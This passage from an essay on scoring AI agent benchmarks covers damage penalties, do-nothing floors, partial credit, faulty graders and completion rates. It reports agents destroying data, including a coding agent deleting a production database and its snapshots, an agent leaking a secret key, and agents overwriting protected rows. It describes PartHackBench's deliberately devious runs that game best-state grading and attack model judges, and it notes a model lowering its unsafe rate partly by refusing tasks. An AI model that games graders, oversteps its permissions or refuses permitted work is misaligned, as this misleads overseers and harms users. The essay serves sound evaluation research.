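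- **Which operations the agent's account allows.** On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database. Forbidding these reduced the trials with permanent loss of original records from 48 to 0. On PostgreSQL the number stayed at 21, because the restricted account could still delete individual rows.
- **The model.** With unrestricted access, the rate of permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% between models, about as wide as the range between database systems.

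The models were small, so the loss rates may not apply to frontier models, though the effects of snapshots and permissions should still apply. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test for Cassandra after seeing their first results, and ran it only seconds after the damage.

In more than half of the trials with permanent loss under unrestricted access (215 of 392), the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. Most of these trials came from a task in which the agent was instructed to remove everything except five named data sets, which did not include the backup. The agent had followed its instructions, so it is debatable whether this was damage, as it is for the comment on the support ticket.

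Checks that use planted records, or canaries, can also miss damage. In 19 of 612 trials of a task to fix a failing report, agents deleted production orders without touching a canary. An agent that deletes five records at random has about a 10% chance of deleting a canary. A closed-world comparison of all the records would have caught the deletions, unless the task authorised them.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

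*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have recorded the complete earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Kaya and colleagues recount a real incident that fails the second condition. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff were able to recover the data a day later only because Amazon had kept a snapshot internally.

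The leak in the password example fails the third condition. Restoring a backup doesn't help because whoever saw the password still knows it, so the company can only make the password useless. The deleted account in Run D may be recoverable if someone recorded its settings, but the other team's software could fail in the meantime. In Run B, an engineer can get the shop running again by finishing the job, but can't recover the sales lost during the outage. Waghmare and Sufi point out that even an action someone can later compensate for may do serious harm first.

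Whether a deletion can be reversed also depends on how soon someone notices it. By default, ClickHouse, another of the databases that Kaya and colleagues tested, lets an operator restore a table within 480 seconds of its deletion, after which the loss is probably permanent.

Undoing a change can also cause new damage. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that another person had made after the agent's. An agent that creates a table and later deletes it may also erase a row that a colleague added to it. The database would then match its starting state, so the state diff would be empty and a closed-world gate would find no side effects.

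These complications make it hard to set a penalty by severity. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-suggested ratings, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Where the grader can attempt a recovery, as Kaya and colleagues did, the result is better evidence of reversibility than a rating.

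### Subtracting damage or reporting it separately

The strongest argument for subtracting damage from the headline score is that people use that score to rank agents. If damage appears only in a separate column, a reckless agent can rank first, and developers have little reason to make it more careful. Training also usually needs a single number. A separate damage rate can also make an agent look safe when it does very little. On ClawsBench, agents without instructions for using the services took unsafe actions in 0–4% of the safety runs but succeeded on only 0–8% of the ordinary tasks.

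The strongest reason to report damage separately is that the same damage matters more to some users than to others. A wrong calendar entry matters little to most people, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital. A combined score also hides whether an agent's problem is failing tasks or acting unsafely. With full instructions on ClawsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 63% of ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 23% of safety runs, compared with 53% and 7% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's low unsafe rate came partly from refusing tasks, which its developers could not tell from a combined score.

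Reporting goals met and unauthorised changes separately also shows the trade-offs of a safety measure. On 115 SABENCH tasks, telling three models to ask before certain risky changes cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but lowered the share of goals met by 13–17 percentage points. Someone who looked only at goals would conclude that the instruction had made the agents worse.

A benchmark can also report how often agents finish without doing damage. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on PostgreSQL faults in 848 automated runs. The agents achieved the required outcome in 19.6% of runs but passed safely in only 12.4%. If every safe pass also achieved the outcome, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint. A human database administrator passed safely in 93.4% of cases.

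Separate reporting is the better choice for published results, because readers can combine the figures themselves. In the LegacyWorld results, suppose a valid success is worth 1, a valid failure 0 and an invalid outcome $-k$. Over the 28 workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 then scores $22 - 3k$, Kimi K2.5 scores $12 - 10k$ and GPT-5.4 scores 1. Opus scores highest if $k$ is below 7, and Kimi is worse than no agent if $k$ is above 1.2. These thresholds are rough because each agent had only 28 runs. If one more of Opus's successes had been invalid, its threshold would have fallen from 7 to 5.

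## Credit the agent did not earn and credit it was wrongly denied

Run A in the password example gets a quarter of the marks because the shop was healthy, but it was already healthy before the run. Penalties for damage do not remove this credit. A partial score is hard to interpret without the scenario's floor, which is the score an agent gets by doing nothing.

### Floors in FDE-Bench

Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, measured the floor on each of their 136 tasks. The agent has to set up an application as a running system, or repair a setup that is broken. It can experiment on live software, but it submits configuration files, and the grader rebuilds the system from these files in a clean environment. Four results, each 1 or 0, determine the score: whether the system builds ($b$), whether it starts and stays ready ($r$), whether it behaves correctly ($e$) and whether it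 meets the remaining requirements ($c$), such as a ban on plain-text passwords. The score is

$$s = 0.25\,(b + br + bre + brc),$$

so a system that does not build scores 0, and one that builds but does not start scores 0.25.

Each of the four results combines several checks. In a pilot, Ding and colleagues scored the last two results by the fraction of checks passed. A single failed check then produced five different scores across seven tasks, because the task writers had written different numbers of checks.

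The do-nothing baseline, which submits the files unchanged, completed no task but averaged 0.217. It scored above zero on 65 of the 136 tasks and reached 0.75 on 20 of them. Almost all of this credit came from the 70 repair tasks, where it averaged 0.418, compared with 0.004 on the 66 tasks that require a new setup. A repair task starts from a working configuration with a fault added. If the fault is an alert that never fires, for example, the unchanged system may still build, start and meet the remaining requirements, which earns 0.75.

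A second baseline, the generic stub, submits a minimal program that answers on the right network port. It averaged 0.438 and scored exactly 0.50 on 100 tasks, since such a program builds and starts easily. A third baseline copies the written specification into configuration files without opening the application's code and averaged 0.335.

All-or-nothing scoring can also give agents credit they did not earn. In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent that just prints all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Repeating the tasks doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's scores, because it passes the same tasks every time.

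An agent that does nothing can outscore one that attempts the task. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test of how well language models convert database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. One measure compared the output of the old code with that of the new code and treated two empty outputs as identical. Oracle produced no output on 11 of the first 20 pieces of code, so an empty conversion matched it on those. The empty conversion outscored the real agent on every headline measure published up to that point. The paper's rule is to use a measure as a headline only if a reference agent beats the agent that does nothing, and never to train or tune an agent on a measure that fails this test.

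### Two ways to correct for the floor

The simplest correction is to drop every check that already passes at the start, which in the password example is the health check. Run A then scores 0, as it should, but Run B scores 1/3, because the agent no longer earns credit for keeping the service healthy.

The other correction keeps all the checks and rescales the score. If $S$ is the raw score and $f$ is the floor, the corrected score is

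$$S' = \frac{S - f}{1 - f}.$$

Doing nothing now scores 0 and finishing still scores 1. Suppose that $a$ of $m$ equally weighted checks pass at the start, and that the agent makes $g$ further checks pass and causes $l$ of the original ones to fail. Then $S - f = (g - l)/m$ and $1 - f = (m - a)/m$, so

$$S' = \frac{g - l}{m - a}.$$

Dropping the checks gives $g/(m - a)$. The only difference is $l$, the number of things that worked before the agent acted and no longer do. The table includes an invented Run E, in which the agent only crashes the shop.

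| Run | Fraction of checks | Health check dropped | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B: database only | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C: ticket left open | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D: account deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: shop crashed | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

Rescaling is the better of the two because a score below zero means the run was worse than no run. It still gives Runs A and B the same score, since breaking one check cancels one gain. An author who thinks an outage should outweigh one gain can make the health check a gate instead.

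The formula fails when the floor $f$ is 1, as it is for the τ-bench requests that the agent should refuse. Since $1 - f$ is then zero, no rescaling can distinguish an agent that refused properly from one that never replied. The grader needs other evidence for these requests, such as the reply or the action log.

Rescaling doesn't change how agents rank on a single scenario, but it can change their averages over scenarios with different floors. A benchmark can rescale each scenario's score and then average the results, or it can rescale the average score using the average floor. The second method weights scenario $j$ by $1 - f_j$, so a scenario that starts almost finished has little effect on the result.

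Applying the second method to FDE-Bench requires only averages. The table shows the results for the highest- and lowest-scoring models, first with the do-nothing baseline as the floor and then with the stub.

| Model and type of task | Raw score | Do-nothing as floor | Stub as floor | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, repair | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, new setup | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 62% |
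| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, repair | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, new setup | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 36% |

For new setups, subtracting the do-nothing floor changes almost nothing, because an empty folder earns no credit. The stub, a trivial program, earns nearly half marks, and subtracting its score removes more than half of the weaker model's score. A low do-nothing floor therefore doesn't guarantee that credit is hard to earn.

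Gemini-3.6-Flash's unfinished runs on new setups must have averaged about 0.41, slightly less than the stub's 0.44. The comparison is rough because the stub's average covers all 66 tasks, while the model's covers only the ones it failed, which were probably harder. Even so, an average of 0.41 does not mean that these runs were nearly halfway to a working system.

A single idle run is not enough to measure the floor when results depend partly on chance. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on interactive behavioural experiments, runs a script that presses random valid keys ten times on each of its ten tasks. The same code scores the script and the real agents. The script averaged 0.184 on one group of measures because some statistical tests come out positive by luck. After an earlier round showed that random key presses passed four measures too easily, *CogArena* tightened two, replaced one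 and dropped one.

### Credit for progress that is later undone

Suppose an agent completes the whole password job, then sees an unrelated error and restores the old password in the database. The leaked password works again, and the shop goes down because its configuration still has the new password. Two of the four checks pass on the final state, so it scores 0.5. A grader that awards credit when the agent reaches each milestone and never takes it back would give full marks.

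If $c_i(s_t)$ is the result of check $i$ at step $t$ and the run ends at step $T$, the two scores are

$$S_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_T), \qquad S_{\text{best}} = \max_{t \le T}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(s_t).$$

Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, tested how much unearned credit the second kind of score gives. A devious run may score higher than an honest one because it achieved more, so they compared runs in matched pairs. The honest run stops partway through the task. The devious run may do and undo anything, but it must end with the same checks passed and failed. The agent, rather than some other actor, must also be responsible for the same passed checks in both runs. Any difference in score between the two runs is then unearned.

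In a simple case, an honest run and its partner both end with two of three checks passed, but the partner briefly passes all three before reversing the last change. The partner scores 1 if graded on its best state and 2/3, the same as the honest run, if graded on its final state.

Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the partner runs for 18 tasks, with three attempts at each, and it produced a valid match for 15. Scoring each run by the best state it reached gave these runs an average of 0.252 more than the honest runs they were paired with (95% interval 0.154 to 0.351). The excess ranged from 0 to 0.6 and was above 0.1 in ten of the 15 pairs.

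A second test starts from the honest run and undoes something the agent had achieved, so the score should fall. The best-state rule missed all 14 of these rollbacks because it uses the maximum score, which cannot fall.

| Scoring method | Average unearned credit | Rollbacks caught | Average error on honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best state reached | 0.252 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| Final state | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
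| DeepSeek as judge | 0.022 | 10 of 14 | 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.017 | 12 of 14 | 0.041 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | – | 0.540 |

The perfect results for the final state follow from the experiment's design, so they confirm only that it works as intended. The pairs match on the final checks, so any score computed from those checks must be equal within each pair. A rollback, by definition, makes one of the checks fail. The error is zero because the paper defines progress as the fraction of checks passed at the end.

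The results for the two model judges are real measurements. The DeepSeek judge was given the public list of checks, while Gemini first wrote its own checklist from the task's instruction. Both gave far less unearned credit than the best-state rule, but DeepSeek missed four rollbacks and Gemini missed two. When the attacker wrote runs aimed specifically at them, the average unearned credit rose to 0.069 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Gemini. There is little reason to use a model judge when a grader can read the final state directly, though a model may be needed for requirements that no program can test.

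All-or-nothing scoring also gives no unearned credit in this experiment, but its average error is 0.540. Every honest run was unfinished and scored zero, so the error equals the average progress of those runs. The figure fairly illustrates how much information the rule discards, but it depends on the set of runs. It would be smaller if many runs were completed and larger if most stopped just short.

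The environment is small and artificial. Its tasks have three to five checks on simple records, with no network, no other users and no random failures. Yang and colleagues asked a model to attack the scoring, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary agent would reach a milestone and then undo it. In practice, agents may do this mostly by accident, as in the password case.

All of the checks in the experiment test conditions that should last. But some changes to a live system are meant to be temporary, such as a maintenance page that goes up before an update and comes down afterwards. The final state holds no trace of that page, so a grader must check the action log to give credit for it.

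### Full marks for an empty file

An agent can also receive credit for nothing because the grader is faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks, looking for scores obtained without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. In one WildClawBench run, an agent asked to summarise a book chapter read the chapter and stopped, leaving an empty submission. The benchmark's own validity test marked the submission as invalid, but the grader gave it a perfect score. Once the score depended on that test, it fell from 1 to 0.

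In most of the other cases that Shao and colleagues found, the agent used a shortcut, such as looking up a published solution. Here the agent had no strategy at all, so monitoring agents for cheating would not have revealed the problem, but scoring an empty submission before release would have. The audit doesn't show how common such faults are. It flagged six of 105 WildClawBench runs for various reasons, but the researchers had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. The initial judgments also came from a language model, which missed nine of the 38 cases that humans had labeled on another benchmark.

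A faulty grader can also wrongly deny credit. In one task from another benchmark in the audit, two parts of a settings file contradict each other, which can force a score of zero whatever the agent does.

### Correct work recorded as failure

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents worked on websites, business software and desktop computers. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected it. Another seven runs (4.7%) were on broken tasks that no agent could have completed, and five remained unclear.

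The errors depended on how each benchmark grades. WebArena, which compares answers with expected text among other tests, rejected correct work in five of the 23 failures sampled, including one where the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a desktop computer, did so in eight of 57, mostly because the agent had found a valid solution that the benchmark's designers had not foreseen. One of its broken tasks required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena, which checks records and fields in business software, had no detected errors in 24 failures. That is encouraging for graders that read a database, though with 24 runs the true error rate could still be above 10%.

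Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The labels for those 104 runs differed a good deal. One model labelled 7.7% of the failures as wrongly scored, while one human group labelled 20.2% that way. Without screenshots, both models found fewer cases of wrongly rejected work, with one finding eight instead of 14 and the other six instead of ten.

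The 10.7% is not enough to correct a published completion rate, because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures. If 20% of runs pass and a tenth of the rest were also correct, counting those raises the rate to about 28%, but removing undeserved passes would lower it by an unknown amount. The share of failures that were graded wrongly probably also grows as agents improve, because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes of its own while the grader's mistakes stay the same.

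Partial credit makes a score less sensitive to checks that wrongly fail. Suppose each check wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. In a scenario with 27 checks, the average in OSWorld 2.0, a flawless run passes every check with probability $0.99^{27} \approx 0.76$. The completion rate therefore counts nearly a quarter of flawless runs as failures, while the average partial score across all flawless runs is 0.99.

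That protection disappears when one check controls the credit for the others. The ticket for one FDE-Bench task says that the grader will build and deploy the system, but doesn't mention that the grader tries to download the finished software package in between. Claude Sonnet 5's files built correctly but failed at the download step, which counts as part of building, so the run scored 0. Six of the seven models in the main comparison got past that step and three of those completed the task, so it was possible, but a zero still greatly understates Sonnet's work.

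Unstated requirements can deny credit more widely. Ding and colleagues found 63 cases in which their grader tested something the specification never mentioned. Almost half concerned how long the system had to stay up. They have since fixed 56 of the 63, and the other seven did not change any run's score.

### A grader that changed the database

The largest error in these studies came from reading a database at the wrong moment. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined how τ-bench decides whether an agent has left the right data behind:

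1. It records a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution.
3. It compares the new fingerprint with the first one.

The result is correct, but the function never restores the agent's data. If another program calls the function afterwards to get a score, the function takes its first fingerprint from a database that already contains the reference solution. The two fingerprints then match, so even an agent that changed nothing would pass the database test.

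τ-bench's own software reads the score only once, so this fault doesn't affect it. Chen's evaluation software scored each run again after the session had ended. To correct the results, Chen repeated every recorded tool call on a clean copy of the database. All 33,402 calls returned the same text as before, which is good evidence that the copies went through the same states as the originals. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 had originally passed the database test, but only 2,883 passed after the correction. The success rate, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

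The error also changed how the models ranked. When it was corrected, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.0% to 64.4%, and from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 97.7% to 73.1% and took first place, though its lead over Qwen3.8-Max is too small to be meaningful. The error helped agents only when they failed, so models that failed more often gained more.

### Tests that a grader should pass

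A benchmark's author can find many of these errors by testing the grader on runs whose correct scores are already known. For the password example, five tests would cover the main risks.

| Test | What the grader scores | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Run A | The known floor, and not a pass |
| Reference solution | A script that does the whole job | 1 |
| Alternative solution | A script that creates a new database account for the shop and deletes the old one | 1 |
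| Known damage | The reference solution, plus the deletion of another team's account | Less than 1 |
| Repeated scoring | Any of these runs, scored twice | The same score, and an unchanged system |

The four checks would fail two of these tests. The version written as assertions looks for an updated account, so it would reject the alternative solution, which adds a new account. The checks would also miss the deleted account, as in Run D.

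*Anchor* (2026), a benchmark built on the business software Odoo, ran its grader on 300 tasks without any agent, and all 300 scored zero. FDE-Bench rejects any task that the do-nothing baseline or the stub completes. It also rejects tasks that can be solved by copying the specification. It added this rule after a program that did nothing but copy fully solved its pilot tasks. The early specifications had revealed 58 of the 61 values in the hidden checks.

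A low score can mean that a task is hard or that it is impossible, and only a successful run shows that it is possible. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) makes this point about training tasks, and accepts them only if a reference run succeeds and invalid outcomes score lower. The reference run also needs repeating, because benchmarks change. In FDE-Bench, one reference solution stopped working when a setting went missing during packaging. Fu and colleagues rerun a scripted repair and an agent that does nothing in every experiment on Incident-Arena. In the experiment they report, the repair scored 1 and the do-nothing agent scored 0 on all 17 tasks.

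**Alternative solutions.** FDE-Bench includes an alternative solution for each of its 136 tasks, and according to the records, it passed on 132. This helps guard against a grader that accepts only its author's method, but one alternative can't represent every valid approach. An author can find more by reading failed runs, as Dong and colleagues did.

Each rollback in PartHackBench is a damage test, which undoes something and checks whether the score falls. A benchmark author can also try shortcuts. In Anchor, an agent places purchase orders and can edit the price on each line, so it could appear to save money by typing a lower number. The grader therefore calculates the cost from the suppliers' offers and separately checks whether the typed price is right. The partial score in these tests matters even if the run doesn't pass. In FDE-Bench, none of three deliberate attacks completed a task,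 but a health test that checks nothing was enough to earn the credit for being ready.

A test that scores the same run twice should compare the database before and after scoring, as well as the two scores. When Chen planted defects in graders, a test that compared only the verdicts of two successive readings caught none of them, while tests that also compared the database did much better. The grader should also give the same result whatever order it scores the runs in, and restore the data if it crashes halfway.

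Chen's full set of eight tests caught 54 of 57 planted defects that changed the grader's behaviour, and reported no defects in the repaired grader. The same person designed the defects and the tests, so unknown defects would probably be harder to catch. All eight tests missed a known weakness in τ-bench, which accepts a required number if it appears anywhere inside a longer one. An agent that should report a refund of $12 would therefore also pass if it reported $120. None of the tests included a wrong answer that close to the right one, and an author would have to add such cases by hand.

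## What a partial score says about finishing the task

Even with a sound grader, readers can infer little about the completion rate from an average partial score. An agent could average 0.6 by finishing 60% of its runs and achieving nothing in the others, or by passing 60% of the checks in every run and never finishing.

### How far one measure limits the other

Suppose every task has $n$ equally weighted checks. Let $m$ be the average partial score over all runs and $c$ the completion rate. As with any mean of fractions, $c$ cannot exceed $m$. A completed run scores 1, and an unfinished run, which fails at least one check, scores at most $1 - 1/n$. Therefore

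$$m \le c + (1 - c)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

and solving for $c$ gives the lower limit:

$$1 - n(1 - m) \;\le\; c \;\le\; m.$$

The term $n(1-m)$ is the average number of failed checks per run. With a score of 0.9 and five checks per task, runs fail an average of 0.5 checks, so at least half of the runs must have passed every check. With 27 checks, the same score means an average of 2.7 failed checks per run, and there may be no run that passed them all.

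| Checks per task | Completion rate guaranteed by a score of 0.9 | Score needed to guarantee a completion rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 56 | 0 | 0.99 |

Unequal weights weaken the guarantee, because an agent can fail a check with a small weight and lose very little of its score. The upper limit on the completion rate holds for any weights, but not for pooled averages, which can fall below that rate.

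An agent can earn a high partial score while completing few tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on the Legal Agent Benchmark, in which agents draft legal documents and a language model grades them against a median of 56 criteria per task. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the criteria on average but completed only 19.1% of the tasks. On a separate set of 120 tasks, which Artificial Analysis ran at a slightly lower effort setting, it met a larger share of the criteria (93.3%) but completed a smaller share of the tasks (16.7%). These tasks produce documents rather than changes to a live system, but the same arithmetic relates partial scores to completions in both cases.

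### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, reports both measures. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by reading the company's rules, matching receipts to bank charges and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent sees the computer through screenshots and has up to 500 steps.

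The grader applies about 27 checks per task to the final state, whatever order the agent worked in. Most checks are ordinary programs. Checks by a language model account for 11.5% of the total score and no more than half the score on any task. A separate safety audit looks for side effects, which don't lower either measure. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project but leaked a secret key along with it.

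The benchmark's creators audited each task in three stages. A coding agent wrote tests for the grader, two people completed the task, and several strong AI agents then attempted it. The audits looked for undeserved credit and for correct work that the grader rejected. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route but the grader checked only the places along the way, a driving route would pass.

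The table gives the main results. The last column uses the formula $(m - c)/(1 - c)$, as for ITBench's wrong diagnoses. The first three models could take several actions per step, while the others could take only one.

| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Average of the unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
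| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 0.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 21.5% | 2.8% | 0.19 |

Probably little of this credit comes from checks that pass before the agent starts. MiniMax M3 scored zero on 45% of the tasks, so an agent that did nothing would probably score zero on many of them too.

Opus 4.8 completed far more tasks than its partial score would suggest if each check were a separate gamble. If every check passed with a probability of 0.548, independently of the others, an agent would pass all 27 with a probability of

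$$0.548^{27} \approx 0.00000009,$$

or about once in 11 million runs. Opus 4.8 did it about once in five. Checks within a task must therefore tend to pass or fail together. Some tasks may simply suit the agent better than others, or one mistake, such as relying on an outdated rule, may spoil many checks at once. The averages don't show which explanation matters more, but in either case 54.8% is a poor description of a typical run.

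#### Longer tasks and more steps

Completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any task longer than that.

The breakdown by difficulty in *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that partial scores also fall on the longest tasks, although the paper reports that they stay high. Averaged over five models, the partial score was below 0.3 on 76% of tasks that take a person more than two hours, compared with 57% of medium-length tasks and 44% of those under half an hour. The five include weak models, so the strongest agents' scores may fall less.

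As tasks get longer, the completion rate would fall faster than the partial score even if agents handled each part of a long task as well as each part of a short one. If each check passes 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent completes 60% of tasks with 10 checks, 25% with 27 and 5% with 60, while its partial score stays at 0.95. Real checks are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the drop, but completion still falls as the number of checks grows.

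Giving an agent more steps can also affect the two measures differently. These are the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard's results for Opus 4.7 with one action per step:

| Maximum steps | Partial score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20.3% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 39.8% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 49.1% | 13.9% |

The first extension of the step limit raised both partial credit and the number of completed tasks. The second added more than nine points of partial credit but only one completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks at all three limits, though its partial score rose from 46.7% at 150 steps to 49.5% at 300.

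#### Newer models

Scores have risen a good deal since then. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard with a partial score of 77.7% and a completion rate of 44.3%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 69.6% and 39.3%. Opus 5's unfinished runs also got further than earlier ones, with an average partial score of about 60%.

A second entry for Opus 5, at the same effort and with the same kind of tools, scored only 68.3% and 31.4%. The gap between the two Opus 5 entries is larger than the gap between first and second place. Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, warns that the June and August releases of OSWorld 2.0 differ in their tasks and grading, and that some developers use only part of the benchmark. Anthropic reports 77.9% and 41.7% for Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs per task, after correcting some of the tasks and grading scripts.

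Developers don't always publish both measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, but no completion rate. With about 27 checks per task, the limits derived above allow anything from 0% to 72.6%. Other systems with almost the same partial score offer a better guide:

| System | Partial score | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
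| Claude Opus 5, second-highest effort | 73.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% |

Astra's completion rate may well be similar, but the task sets differ, and a range of eight points is wide when the rates are around a third. Even organisations that have both figures disagree about which to put first. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the completion rate for OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score because that score separates the systems better.

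### When the two measures rank agents differently

On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but a lower completion rate (13.0% to 18.2%). Opus scored zero on more tasks (31% to 19%) but earned more credit on average on the rest. These figures imply that runs earning some but not all of the credit averaged at least 0.6 for Opus and about 0.54 for GPT-5.5.

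The models also failed in different ways. In one task, they had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet while new instructions kept arriving by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus left the row alone but missed one approval.

The difference in completion is only five or six tasks, so it may be partly luck. Some reversals between settings of a single model may also be partly luck. Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.6 points of partial credit when its reasoning effort went from medium to maximum, but completed one fewer task. On the leaderboard, Opus 5 had a higher partial score at its second-highest effort setting than at the one below, but completed fewer tasks. A second pair of entries for the same two settings shows no reversal.

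#### Agent-Diff

Agent-Diff gives stronger evidence that the two measures can disagree. Pysklo and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of the 224 office tasks. The partial score is the share of assertions a run satisfies, or zero if the run has any side effect. These results are from runs without documentation.

| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Rank by score | Rank by completion |
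|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1 | 76% | 1 | 1 |
| Devstral 2512 | 86.0 | 74% | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 79.2 | 65% | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 75.4 | 64% | 4 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67% | 6 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29% | 9 | 9 |

Grok and Gemini are practically tied on the partial score, since each score is uncertain by about three points. But Gemini finishes two tasks in three and Grok about half, a 15-point gap that is unlikely to be chance with this many tasks. A company choosing between them by partial score would see no reason to prefer Gemini.

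Gemini's unfinished runs must have scored much lower than Grok's. Agent-Diff's gate may explain part of this gap, if Gemini more often came close to finishing but made an unwanted change. Publishing how many runs failed the gate would show whether it does.

The partial scores call for some caution. Pysklo and colleagues also publish a score for each of the four services, and the overall score should be an average of these, weighted the same way for every model. But no single set of weights produces all the published overall scores. Qwen's is possible only if Linear has more than half of the weight, while Grok's is possible only if Calendar and Slack together have at least 80%. If each service is weighted by its number of tasks, Gemini scores 75.7 and Grok 69.9, so which of the two has the higher partial score depends on the averaging method. The completion rates don't depend on these weights.

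Documentation also affected the two measures differently. When Pysklo and colleagues gave the agents documentation for the service they were using, the completion rate rose by an average of 7.0 points, with an uncertainty of 2.3. The partial score rose by 2.4, with an estimated probability of only 73% that the improvement was real.

Documentation may help agents finish simple tasks but do less for complex ones with many assertions. The scoring rule would amplify this pattern because it pools the assertions of all tasks, so finishing a task with one assertion adds no more to the score than satisfying one more assertion in a long, unfinished task.

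On Google Calendar, completion rose by 8.4 points, but the partial score rose by only 0.3. Each newly completed run must have passed at least one more assertion, so other runs almost certainly lost credit. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on Calendar fell by 11.9 points with documentation, while Qwen's rose by 12.3.

### What partial scores add

On OSWorld 2.0, the partial score can separate some weak agents that the completion rate cannot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and MiniMax M3 completed five, a difference that could easily be luck, but their partial scores of 41.5% and 22.3% leave little doubt that Sonnet got further. The partial scores of MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus are within one point of each other, so neither measure clearly separates these three.

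#### Locating failures

The results of individual checks can show what an agent failed to do. Most of the evidence for this comes from graders that follow the agent's work instead of reading only the final state. One task in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) asks an agent to create a software package and serve it to other programs. In the failed run, the agent got the package's name, version and code right, but it didn't build a file for distribution or start the server. It met four of six requirements, and a developer can use the list to see where to look next.

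*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) applies this approach to more than 300 desktop tasks, with over 2,800 subgoals and 67,000 human annotations. Language models judge which subgoals an agent fulfilled. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which grades the end result.

The completion rate could not be higher than the average partial score if both figures measured the same runs against the same requirements. It may be higher here partly because an agent can reach the right end result without fulfilling every subgoal. Such a subgoal score can help a developer find wasted or mistaken steps, but it isn't a more detailed version of the final-state score.

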